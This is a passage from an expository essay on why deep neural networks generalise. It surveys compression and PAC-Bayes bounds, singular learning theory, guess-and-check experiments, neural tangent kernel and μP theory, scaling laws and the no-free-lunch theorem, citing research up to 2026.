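Compression provides both. Hoeffding's inequality covers a single classifier chosen in advance, with a small probability δ that the limit fails. To cover many classifiers at once, one has to divide δ between them. The classical method gives them equal shares, but a classifier can instead receive a share that depends on the length of its description. If a file of b bits describes it, its share is 2⁻ᵇ of the total. The shares add up to at most 1, provided that no file is the beginning of another. The result is

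test error ≤ training error + √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

where n is the number of training examples. Because short descriptions are rare, a network that has one gets a tight limit, however many other functions its architecture could represent. The file format can be anything that researchers fix before seeing the data. A bad choice makes the limit loose, but never false.

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, leaving out the small δ term, the limit depends on the size of the file as follows:

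| Size of the network's description | Added to the training error |
|---|---|
| 4.7 million bits (145,578 parameters at 32 bits each) | 5.7 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.83 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.26 |

An addition of 0.83 is hardly useful, since random guessing among ten classes has an error of 0.9. The guarantee starts to be useful at 10,000 bits. To reach that size, researchers delete weights that matter little, store the others with fewer digits, or restrict training to a small number of directions.

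PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea to a distribution Q of networks that do about equally well. They replace b ln 2 with KL(Q‖P), a measure of how far Q is from a distribution P fixed before training. If the weights can vary a good deal without raising the loss, we can specify them less precisely, which takes fewer bits. This is one of the better reasons to expect flat minima to generalise.

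In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method to obtain a non-vacuous bound for a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits. The bound became vacuous when the labels were randomised, so it passed Zhang and colleagues' random-label test. Wilson reports that by 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues could guarantee with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters was wrong on at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images. To get this guarantee from the simple formula above, even a network with no training errors would have to fit into about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes.

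*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) emphasises that bounds obtained by compression apply to the compressed network and may not hold for the original. If the two networks behave almost identically, this hardly matters in practice, but it leaves a gap in the proof.

### How tight are the bounds for language models?

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Its loss on each token, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 11 nats, so any bound above that is vacuous.

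Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, calculated bounds for the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used versions trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most efficient way to spend a given amount of computing power. They give a typical case in which each parameter takes three bits. The model's complexity is then (3 × ln 2) / 20, or about 0.1 nats per training token, and test loss can exceed training loss by at most about 1.8 nats:

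- About 1.2 comes from the complexity multiplied by the loss of uniform guessing.
- About 0.5 comes from mixing some uniform guessing into the predictions, so that no single token can have an unlimited loss.
- About 0.1 comes from storing the parameters less precisely, and a few hundredths from the variation of the loss between tokens.

Training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound guarantees a loss of about 3.8 on new tokens. The model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14% in training, and the bound guarantees about 2% on new tokens, compared with 0.002% for uniform guessing. The bound is far from vacuous but still very loose, because the actual gap between training loss and loss on new tokens is tiny when models see most of their text only once. It also keeps the preceding text fixed and considers only a fresh draw of the next token, so it does not directly cover new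 documents.

The best current bounds come from a way of describing a model without listing its parameters, introduced in *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026). A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained "student" model and the same random number generator, so both can produce the same numbered list of candidate texts from the student. The sender also has a "teacher" model, which is learning from real data. At each step, the sender uses the teacher to choose a candidate and transmits only its number, and both copies of the student train on that text. If the teacher and student largely agree, almost any candidate will do and the message is very short. Together, the messages completely describe the trained student, and their length depends on how much the student learned from the teacher rather than how many parameters it has.

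For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this description took around one bit per parameter. If Finzi and colleagues' example used one bit instead of three, with no loss of precision, the guaranteed gap would fall from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats. The measured bounds for models with a billion parameters were better than storing each parameter in four bits could give, even with no loss of accuracy.

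Two further findings support the idea that large networks can be simple. Larger models needed fewer total bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, and bits per parameter kept falling as models grew. The bound also reflected memorisation when Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Training loss kept falling, but the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened.

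The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher. Nobody has sent such messages for a large model, because choosing the candidates would take impossibly long. The theorem requires only the length of the messages, which Qiu and colleagues calculate.

### Does the preference come from the architecture?

These results show that trained networks are much simpler than their parameter counts suggest, but not why. One explanation is that most parameter settings that fit the data give simple functions, so almost any training method would find one. The other is that settings that give simple functions are rare among those that fit the data, but gradient descent tends to reach them.

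The architecture could favour simple functions because more weight settings produce them. Suppose every weight is either +1 or −1. If a function requires 20 weights to have particular values and the rest do not matter, about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of all settings produce it. If a function requires 200 particular values, only 2⁻²⁰⁰ of all settings do. Choosing each weight by a coin toss would therefore produce the simpler function 2¹⁸⁰ times as often as the other.

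Real networks seem to behave roughly like this. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews experiments from 2019 by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues. Among networks with random weights, some functions were many orders of magnitude more common than others, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. Mingard and colleagues later weakened this preference for simplicity deliberately, by pushing networks into a "chaotic" regime in which random weights give more irregular functions, and generalisation became worse. Because they intervened on the suspected cause, this is stronger evidence than a correlation.

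The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which gives a more exact measure of how much room a solution occupies. Near an ordinary minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance in every direction. Near a degenerate, or singular, minimum, in some directions it rises more slowly or stays flat. For example, if the loss for a single weight w is w², it is below 0.00000001 only when w is within 0.0001 of zero. If the loss is w⁴, w only has to be within 0.01 of zero, so the degenerate minimum has 100 times as much room. This advantage grows as the loss threshold shrinks, which corresponds to having more data.

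The volume of the region with loss below ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is d/2 for an ordinary minimum with d parameters and smaller for a degenerate one. Neural networks are highly degenerate. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner, which averages over all parameter settings according to how well they explain the data, has an expected excess test loss of about λ/n. So λ is an effective parameter count of the kind Breiman asked for, and unlike raw sharpness, it does not depend on how the weights are scaled. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, concludes that "overparameterised" networks are not really overparameterised, and that generalisation is about more than broad basins in the loss. But the theorem is about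 Bayesian averaging with very large datasets. SGD follows a single path through the parameters, and the theorem does not establish whether it ends up in the same regions.

A larger volume also does not guarantee better generalisation. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, then examined all of them using only the 1% sample. All three fitted that sample. The network trained on the full dataset was by far the best on new digits, but had the smallest and sharpest basin. Training on only the 1% sample never finds this solution, probably because worse solutions take up much more room. More data rules out many of those worse solutions, so the better one takes up a larger share of what remains. Volume can therefore explain which solution training finds on a given dataset, even when a smaller one would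 generalise better.

### Guess and check

One direct way to separate the effects of architecture and training is to set a network's weights at random, keep the network if it gets every training example right, and otherwise try again. If networks found by this "guess and check" method do as well as those trained by gradient descent, the architecture must account for most of the generalisation. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* had already reported training an image classifier with 13 methods, two of which did not use gradients, and all of them generalised far better than a linear model. But even the two without gradients searched for a low loss, whereas guess and check only samples weights at random.

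Chiang, Ni and colleagues tried it in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) and reported that random networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Wilson cites the result as evidence that the biases of gradient descent are helpful but not necessary for respectable generalisation.

The experiment works only for tiny training sets. Coin tosses would correctly label 16 images from two classes about once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 images about once in four billion. Random networks can succeed more often than coin tosses, but the number of attempts needed still grows very quickly as images are added.

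*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison and found that it had been unfair to SGD. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, random networks that fitted the training set classified 82.8% of test images correctly, and SGD reached 83.6%. But SGD had started from much larger weights than usual. Large weights give large scores, so by the time all 16 images were classified correctly, the loss was tiny and SGD had almost no gradient to follow. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The size of the weights did not affect guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same number does not change which class scores highest. SGD also nearly always improved networks that guess and check had found, even though they had no training errors left.

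Wider networks did better with SGD but not with guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to training. Deeper networks did worse, or no better, under both methods. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, but warn that the result may not hold for larger datasets. The architecture still explains some of the generalisation in every case, because random networks that fit 16 images were far more accurate than the 50% expected by chance.

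Other experiments supported the architecture as the explanation. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports that, among networks that fitted the data, the most typical had much higher test accuracy than normally trained ones. Pakman and colleagues report similar results from a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used simulation techniques from molecular physics, although in one example the advantage disappeared for wide networks.

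Pakman and colleagues suspected that the results conflicted because the training sets differed in size. Guess and check had used at most 32 images, and the simulations had used far more. They tested intermediate sizes by estimating how many parameter settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Their method, which comes from statistical physics, takes a random walk through the settings and steers away from combinations it has already visited often. The more strongly it has to steer away from a combination, the more settings have that combination. Some runs took more than three weeks, even for small networks with weights of +1 or −1.

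| Dataset and training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 points |
| Digits, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 points |
| Digits, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 points |
| Clothing, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 points |
| Clothing, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 points |
| Clothing, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 points |

The table gives test accuracies for the simplest of three architectures. Gradient descent's advantage shrank as the amount of data grew, both here and in most of the other comparisons. This could reconcile the earlier findings, but the trend depends on how one measures the advantage. On digits, the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones when both had 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both had 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. It is too early to say that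 the difference would vanish for large datasets, or for networks with ordinary continuous weights.

The bound that counts bits can be applied to guess and check. If a random network fits the training set with probability p, guess and check should find one that fits after about 1/p attempts, and writing down its place in the list of guesses takes about log₂(1/p) bits. When the n training labels are decided by coin tosses, p is at most about 2⁻ⁿ, so the description takes at least about n bits and the bound is at least about 0.59, which is useless for two classes. If random networks fit real labels with a much higher probability than this, the bound guarantees that typical fitting networks generalise. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves a result of this kind.

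### Cases where training matters

Theorems now show that the answer depends on the network. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied the simplified problem of reconstructing a matrix (a table of numbers) from a limited set of measurements in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* The true matrix has low rank, meaning its rows are combinations of a few patterns. The "network" is a product of several matrices of adjustable weights, with or without a nonlinear step between them. Its depth is the number of matrices, and its width is their inner size.

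As the width grows, guess and check becomes no better than choosing weights at random and ignoring the measurements. In a very wide network with random weights, the entries of the product behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measured part of the matrix provides no information about the rest. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent with small starting weights does recover the matrix for networks of depth two. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proof that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent.

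Increasing the depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is very likely to be close to rank one, meaning that every row is nearly a multiple of a single pattern. If the true matrix also has rank one, random networks that fit the measurements are almost certain to recover the rest of the matrix correctly, and the probability of failure falls in proportion to 1/depth. In this case, the architecture alone provides the right preference, without training.

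In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, as predicted. The theorem on width does not cover networks that replace negative sums with zero, and the one on depth requires a network with no nonlinear step. Depth also had the opposite effect in Peleg and Hein's experiments with small sets of images. Neither theorem describes image classifiers, but together they show that training matters in some cases but not all.

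### What does "simple" explain?

Someone could accept all these results and still doubt that simplicity explains generalisation, on the grounds that "simple" has no meaning independent of the network. The standard formal definition is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a function. No procedure can compute it in general, and it depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number could easily exceed the 10,000 bits involved in a useful bound. Wilson's version also treats the architecture as given, so functions that the network naturally expresses count as simpler. In the extreme, "simple" could come to mean "whatever this network tends to produce", which would make the explanation circular. Pakman and colleagues make a similar complaint about volume. They call it "either tautological or ill-defined"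 as a basic explanation, because whether a solution generalises depends on data outside the training set.

A bound calculated after training also doesn't explain why training found a compressible network, which remains unknown. Researchers train a network, measure its training error and compress it, and the theorem then guarantees a level of performance. The guarantee would be the same for any network with the same training error and compressed size, however it was found. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument shows from the training curve that a model's complexity is low, but "falls short of explaining why". The compressed size doesn't show what the network has learned either. A ship classifier that relies on water might compress just as well as one that relies on hulls, and its guarantee for photographs like those in training would be equally valid.

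Wilson has a good answer to the charge of circularity. Anyone can measure a file's size without knowing how the network found its function. For very small problems, researchers can even measure complexity without a network, by how well an ordinary compression program shortens the list of a function's outputs. The bound could also have been vacuous, as it is for random labels, if the chosen description language had not suited the functions that networks learn. Zhang and colleagues had written that no one had yet found a "precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple", and Wilson replies that description length is one.

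This largely explains why having more parameters than examples need not cause overfitting, but not where the preference for short descriptions comes from, which Wilson does not claim to explain. He says that why larger networks are more compressible is an open question, and that researchers are only beginning to understand how scale shapes networks' preferences. His explanation also depends on the data, since a preference for simplicity helps only if the world's regularities are simple in the same sense, and no preference is best for every conceivable problem. Most importantly, he thinks neural networks are distinctive because they learn their own features, whereas the polynomial in his main example has fixed ones. He writes that it is "not entirely clear" why networks learn features so efficiently.

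## What can be calculated about how networks learn?

The questions Wilson leaves open about simplicity and features both concern training, which mathematicians can calculate exactly in a few simplified cases. Simon and colleagues draw on such work in a paper published in April 2026 and revised in November, where they argue that a theory of learning mechanics is emerging. They offer five lines of evidence: simplified networks whose training researchers can solve, limits in which very large networks become simple, empirical laws such as scaling laws, rules for choosing training settings, and similarities between networks trained in different ways.

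### A network with two weights

Take a network that multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that its output is abx. The correct output is sx, where s is the strength of the pattern in the data. The loss is ½(s − w)², where w is the product ab. With very small steps, gradient descent changes a at the rate b(s − w) and b at the rate a(s − w). If the two weights start out equal, the product obeys

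dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size η. Learning is slow at first because w is small, speeds up as w grows, and slows down again as w approaches s. From a starting value w₀, the network has learned half of the pattern at time ln(s/w₀ − 1) / 2s. A network with a single weight w instead obeys dw/dt = s − w. The table compares them, starting from w = 0.001.

| Strength of the pattern | Half learned, one weight | Half learned, two weights |
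|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 38.9 |

The two networks can represent the same functions, but the one with two weights learns strong patterns first. Suppose the weakest pattern is noise and training stops at time 10. The two-weight network has then learned almost all of the two stronger patterns and only 5% of the noise, while the one-weight network has learned all three. This inductive bias comes entirely from how the weights are arranged and trained. The bias would also make the network miss a real but weak pattern, and with enough time the network learns the noise too.

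In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for how larger networks of this type learn. These networks have many weights but no nonlinear step. The correlations between inputs and outputs can be split into independent patterns. With suitable starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, the network learns each pattern separately, according to the same equation. The same bias toward a few strong patterns helps explain why gradient descent with small starting weights can recover a low-rank matrix from incomplete measurements.

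This works well only if the starting weights are small. When they start at w = 0.1, the network half-learns the two stronger patterns at times 1.1 and 1.4, almost together. Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but the equation does not cover them. A network with no nonlinear step can only add up weighted pixels, so it is poor at telling ships from trucks.

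### Infinitely wide networks

Another simplification keeps the nonlinear steps but lets the number of neurons in each layer, N, grow without limit. Theorists then have to scale down the output to stop it growing too. Dividing by √N suits random starting weights, because N random contributions largely cancel and add up to only about √N. But training pushes all the neurons in a helpful direction, so their changes add up. If each neuron's contribution changes by δ, the output changes by Nδ/√N, or √N × δ. With 10,000 neurons, a change of 0.01 in each moves the output by 1. The wider the network, the less each neuron has to change, and in the limit the features stay as they were before training, which theorists call lazy learning.

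In the lazy limit, a function called the neural tangent kernel describes the whole of training. For inputs x and x′ it is K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), where f is the network's output and ∇f its gradient with respect to the parameters. After a small training step on x, whose correct output is y, the output for x′ changes by

η · K(x′, x) · (y − f(x))

If K is large for two photographs of ships, learning the label of one also changes the network's answer for the other. Because K stays fixed, training is a form of linear regression. Theorists can then use the statistics of the inputs to predict the average test error for any function the network is trained to learn.

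The kernel also accounts for a preference for simple functions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates this with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves that have more wiggles at higher degrees. As usually defined, the high-degree curves are smaller on average, so they need larger coefficients to have the same effect. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest coefficients that fit the data, so it fits as much of the data as it can with low-degree curves and uses high-degree ones only for what is left. The result resembles Wilson's penalised polynomial, but without an explicit penalty. In an infinitely wide lazy network, the architecture determines the kernel K and therefore which functions the network learns easily, so at least in this limit, theorists can derive the preference that Wilson had to assume.

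Real networks usually behave differently, because their features change. If a label depends on a single combination of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, a network that learns features can find this combination and ignore the rest, which a fixed kernel cannot do. Theorists have proved that networks need fewer examples than kernels for several problems of this kind, and kernel theory often overestimates how much data a network needs. The theory may be more accurate for fine-tuning, where engineers briefly train an existing language model on a new task.

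Around 2018, several groups studied networks whose output is divided by N instead of √N. With this scaling, changing every neuron's contribution by δ changes the output by only δ, so the neurons have to change substantially however many there are. In this mean-field limit, theorists track the distribution of all the neurons instead of each one separately. Features can adapt to the data, which is called rich learning.

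A small experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues reproduce, shows that the same finite network can be rich or lazy depending on the number that multiplies its output. Chizat and colleagues trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. In the rich case, they multiplied the output by 0.1, and the weights grew and lined up with the directions of the three neurons. In the lazy case, they multiplied it by 30, and the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

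The mean-field limit correctly predicts that neurons specialise and that weights grow in the directions that matter for the task. But theorists have no general formula for test error in this limit like the one for kernels. They can solve special cases, such as networks with one intermediate layer and random inputs, but Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no unified framework covers deep networks that learn features.

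### Choosing the step size on a small model

Greg Yang and colleagues extended the feature-learning limit to deep networks and worked out a practical rule for how the starting weights and step sizes should depend on width. The rule is called the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP.

Suppose a neuron has N inputs of size about 1, and each training step changes every weight by about η, as Adam roughly does. If the changes all push the same way, the neuron's total changes by about Nη. With η = 0.001, this is 0.26 for 256 inputs and 8.2 for 8,192 inputs, so a step size that suits the small network may be far too large for the big one. μP makes the step size for such layers proportional to 1/N, which keeps the change at 0.26.

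Engineers can then find the best step size on a narrow model, which takes less compute to train, and use it for a wide one. In experiments with transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the best step size fell as width increased under the usual scaling but stayed nearly constant under μP. This lets engineers predict a good step size for a network before training it, but not how well the network will do on new examples.

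The mathematics also describes infinitely wide networks, and does not fully explain why the transfer works so well at practical widths. Later studies suggest that the best settings depend largely on a few statistics that stop changing early as networks get wider. Depth is less settled, because theorists can divide each layer's contribution by the depth or by its square root, and it is unclear which limit is more relevant. The two choices lead transformers to qualitatively different solutions.

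### Training at the edge of stability

Step size also affects the path that training takes. Near a minimum where the loss is ½λx², each step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01, a curvature λ of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, so x overshoots the minimum but still converges. A curvature of 250 gives −1.5, so x moves further away with each step. Training converges only if λ is below 2/η, which is 200 in this example.

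In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, using all the training examples at every step. The sharpness, measured here as the largest curvature in any direction, rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. They called this the edge of stability. One would have expected training to stay well below this boundary or break down.

The two-weight network helps to explain why training does not break down. If the correct product is 1, the weights 1 and 1 fit as well as 4 and 0.25. The sharpness at a minimum is a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 16 for the second. With infinitely small steps, a² − b² never changes, so training cannot move from the sharp minimum to the flat one. With step size η, each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(1 − ab)². If the errors are not too large, overshooting therefore makes the weights more equal and leads towards flatter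 minima.

In 2022 Alex Damian and colleagues found a similar feedback in general networks, in which oscillations in a sharp direction push the weights towards places with lower curvature. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues described the average path of the weights as gradient descent with tiny steps plus a penalty on curvature, and this closely matched the training of realistic networks. The description does not yet fully cover training on small random batches.

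These results also complicate the idea that sharpness explains generalisation. A run with η = 0.01 tends to end near a sharpness of 200 and one with η = 0.1 near 20, so sharpness depends partly on the step size. Nobody has explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks, or why lower curvature sometimes improves test accuracy. *thoughts on learning mechanics* (2026), a sympathetic response by a researcher in the field, suggests that flatness may be a proxy for some more fundamental property.

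### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are the most widely used regularities in the subject. A common version, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 for their Chinchilla models, gives the loss of a language model as

L = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and researchers fit all five constants to the results of smaller training runs. The exponents show how quickly the rest of the loss falls. If β is 0.14, ten times as much data reduces the last term by 28%, and halving it takes about 140 times as much.

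Such formulas can be very accurate. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law fitted to models with up to 4 billion parameters predicted the loss of larger ones with a mean error of 1.34%. A quadratic formula did better, with 0.79%, so a good fit is not strong evidence that the power law is exactly right. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, leaving out the constant term E raised the prediction error for one set of large models from about 6% to 22%.

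*Skaling* (2026) reports that even the standard formula is wrong by several percent when a model is very large for its dataset or very small. The formula assumes that parameters and data contribute separately, and adding one exponent that links them made extrapolation errors 1.5 to 3 times smaller. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also cites a literature survey which found that scaling-law estimates are hard to reproduce and unreliable when they come from small models.

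These formulas are empirical fits. To use one, engineers first have to train several models, and the formula does not explain why its exponents have the values they do. *thoughts on learning mechanics* argues that calculating an exponent from scratch would be a strong test of a theory, because the exponent depends on the data, the architecture and the training method together.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, come closest to passing this test. They consider models that are limited by data and not by size or computing power. More data allows a model to use words from further back in the text, and their theory calculates how much this helps:

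1. Tokens that are n places apart are correlated, and the correlation weakens as n^−β, where β now describes the text.
2. In a dataset of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about 1/√D. A real correlation stands out only if it is larger than this, so the model can look back about D^(1/2β) tokens.
3. Knowing the previous n tokens makes the next one easier to predict, and the uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^−γ.
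4. Together these give a loss that approaches its minimum as D^(−γ/2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of AI-generated short stories, they measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The losses of models trained on these texts agreed with both predictions within statistical uncertainty over most of the range they tested. The theory also correctly predicted how to rescale the learning curves for different context lengths so that they nearly coincided.

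This result is impressive but limited. Counting every possible sequence of words is infeasible, so Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ with trained language models. They therefore did not predict the exponent entirely in advance, although several types of model gave consistent values. They also assume that a model quickly learns to use the words within its reach, and they expect this to be false for kernels and shallow networks. The models they tested could look back only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest models can take in more than 100,000 at once and train on trillions.

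Other researchers have derived power laws from different causes. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) solves a model that predicts each word from the previous one alone and represents words by random lists of numbers. Its loss follows a power law because the lists are too short to keep all the words apart and because a few words are far more common than the rest. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports power laws even for random walks on networks of points, where the data need not have power-law structure.

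*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) attributes the scaling law to the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. To become almost certain of an answer, the network has to keep increasing its scores, and the loss falls with an exponent of 1/3 whatever the data. These mechanisms could all operate under different conditions, but the explanations differ on whether the exponent comes mainly from the data or the network. Simon and colleagues conclude that no framework can yet reliably predict exponents across realistic settings.

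### Which training errors affect new examples?

None of the results so far gives a general account of test error in networks that learn features. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, May 2026) attempts one. It uses the neural tangent kernel but lets it change during training.

Training on one example can affect the network's output on another only by changing the parameters. If a pattern of training errors produces no gradient, it changes no parameters and so cannot affect any other output. Suppose a dataset contains the same photograph twice, labelled +1 and −1. The network will settle on 0 for both, and the contradiction between the labels will not affect any other output. Litman and Guo use "reservoir" for the patterns of error that training never reduces and "signal channel" for the patterns it does. They prove that errors in the reservoir have no effect on test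 predictions, even if the features change a great deal.

Noise in the signal channel can do harm because the network fits it. Litman and Guo prove that, under SGD, this noise has a much smaller effect than the signal. A genuine regularity pushes the parameters the same way in batch after batch, while chance differences between batches push them in random directions. After 10,000 steps, consistent pushes of one unit add up to 10,000 units and random ones to about 100. The proof assumes that replacing two training examples changes the relevant gradients by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. It is exact only if each batch is independent of earlier training, which is no longer true once the network sees the same examples again.

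They also prove that, for squared-error loss, the changes in test predictions are an exact linear function of the changes in training predictions. In a small experiment, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, but the linear function still predicted the changes on test examples with a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 16.5%.

However, the theorem does not forecast anything before training, because calculating the linear function requires the gradients on both training and test inputs throughout the run. The reservoir is also limited as an explanation, because it contains only errors that remain at the end of training. With squared-error loss, the reservoir is empty when a network has fitted every label, including the noisy ones. The explanation for why the noise does little harm then depends on the argument about random pushes, which requires the assumption about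 replacing examples.

The most practical outcome is a rule for ignoring unreliable gradients. In a batch of b examples, the rule updates a parameter only if the square of its average gradient is larger than the variance of the gradient divided by b − 1. For a batch of 101 examples whose gradients have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average must exceed 0.01 in magnitude. On division modulo 97, a small transformer with this rule reached 95% accuracy on new examples after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard method. Litman and Guo also fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on pairs of answers ranked by preference, after reversing 30% of the rankings. The rule raised the model's accuracy from 56.6% to 64.1%. These tests show that the rule is useful when data are noisy or a network would otherwise memorise first, but they are weaker evidence for the theory's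 explanation of why ordinary training generalises without the rule.

### Has the programme lowered its ambition?

The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan reviewed Simon and colleagues' paper in *Quick Paper Review* in April 2026. He found its case that some theory would exist stronger than its case that the theory would be broad or useful. He called learning mechanics "far less ambitious" than even moderate plans to reverse-engineer networks, because it does not try to recover the algorithm a particular network has learned. In his view, the field had mostly explained facts that people already knew. The main exception was μP, which researchers can also derive from experiments or a simple toy model. Engineers had told him that this kind of academic theory was not useful for large language models.

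He partly retracted this within days, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had judged work on infinite width mainly by the neural tangent kernel, and had thought of μP as one brilliant person's achievement. After more reading, he saw that μP built on earlier studies of how signals pass through random networks, and was related to the mean-field work. He now accepted that at least one tradition in the theory had progressed cumulatively and made predictions that proved correct in practice. But he still considered it "far from established" that a theory would explain why overparameterised networks generalise or which features they learn. He pointed out that the infinite-width results do not address the puzzles raised by random labels and the failure of uniform convergence.

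Simon and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They expect a theory of whole language models to take a long time, and argue that "local theories" of small parts are already useful. Besides μP and scaling laws, they cite kernel-based methods for tracing a model's output to particular training examples, and training algorithms that theory helped to design. μP supports their case well, since it helps engineers train a model that nobody can explain, but it does not resolve Chan's objection about scope. Their own list of open problems includes whether training minimises some form of complexity and how to define a feature. Their position is more modest and better supported than the 2018 claim that a satisfactory theory covering generalisation was finally emerging.

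A reader who commented on Chan's review concluded instead that the missing complexity is probably in the data, since such sophisticated theory is so hard to apply to the largest models. Chan replied that the random-label experiments had already shown in 2016 that a theory has to account for what the network is trained to learn. He added that the learner must matter too, because a rock does not generalise however much data it is given.

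## How much of the answer lies in the data?

David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem supports the reader's comment on Chan's review. Wolpert proved that all learning methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, so an explanation of generalisation that mentions only the network must be incomplete.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The small functions that Mingard and colleagues studied show why the theorem holds. For any new input, exactly half of the functions that fit the 64 training examples return 1 and half return 0, so any answer is right for half of them. A learner's accuracy on new inputs, averaged over all these functions, is therefore 50%, whether it is a neural network or guesses at random. If a network scores 90% on some of the functions, it must score below 50% on others.

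Networks of similar design work well on photographs, text, speech and protein sequences. Simon and colleagues conclude that deep learning must rely on properties that all these kinds of data share.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the theorem may not matter much in practice. The theorem gives every function equal weight, and nearly all functions have no pattern. Of the possible tables of 128 outputs, fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the table. Real problems usually do have patterns, and a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from simple data.

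This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem rules out general-purpose learning, but it doesn't identify the relevant kind of simplicity. If we assume only that similar pictures have similar labels, a learner needs a training picture close to every new one. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) explain in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* that the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks only as P^(−1/d), where P is the number of examples and d the number of dimensions. One estimate of ImageNet's effective dimension is about 50, so halving the distance would take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many pictures. This is the curse of dimensionality, and real data must have some further structure that lets networks avoid it.

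### What images, sound and text have in common

Simon and colleagues list several candidate properties of data. Many images and sounds have power-law spectra, meaning that the strength of variations falls as a power of their frequency, so broad, slow variations are strong and fine detail is weak. In kernel theory, patterns that vary strongly in the data take fewer examples to learn, so the spectrum partly determines what a network learns easily. Word frequencies in text also follow a power law, called Zipf's law, in which the hundredth most common word appears roughly 1% as often as the most common one. Some explanations of scaling laws rely on this imbalance.

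Images are also sparse. A photograph is mostly smooth areas separated by edges, so a few edge-like patterns from a large standard set can reproduce it well. Image networks usually develop edge detectors in their first layers, and the visual cortex has them too. Such different systems probably share this feature because they process similar images.

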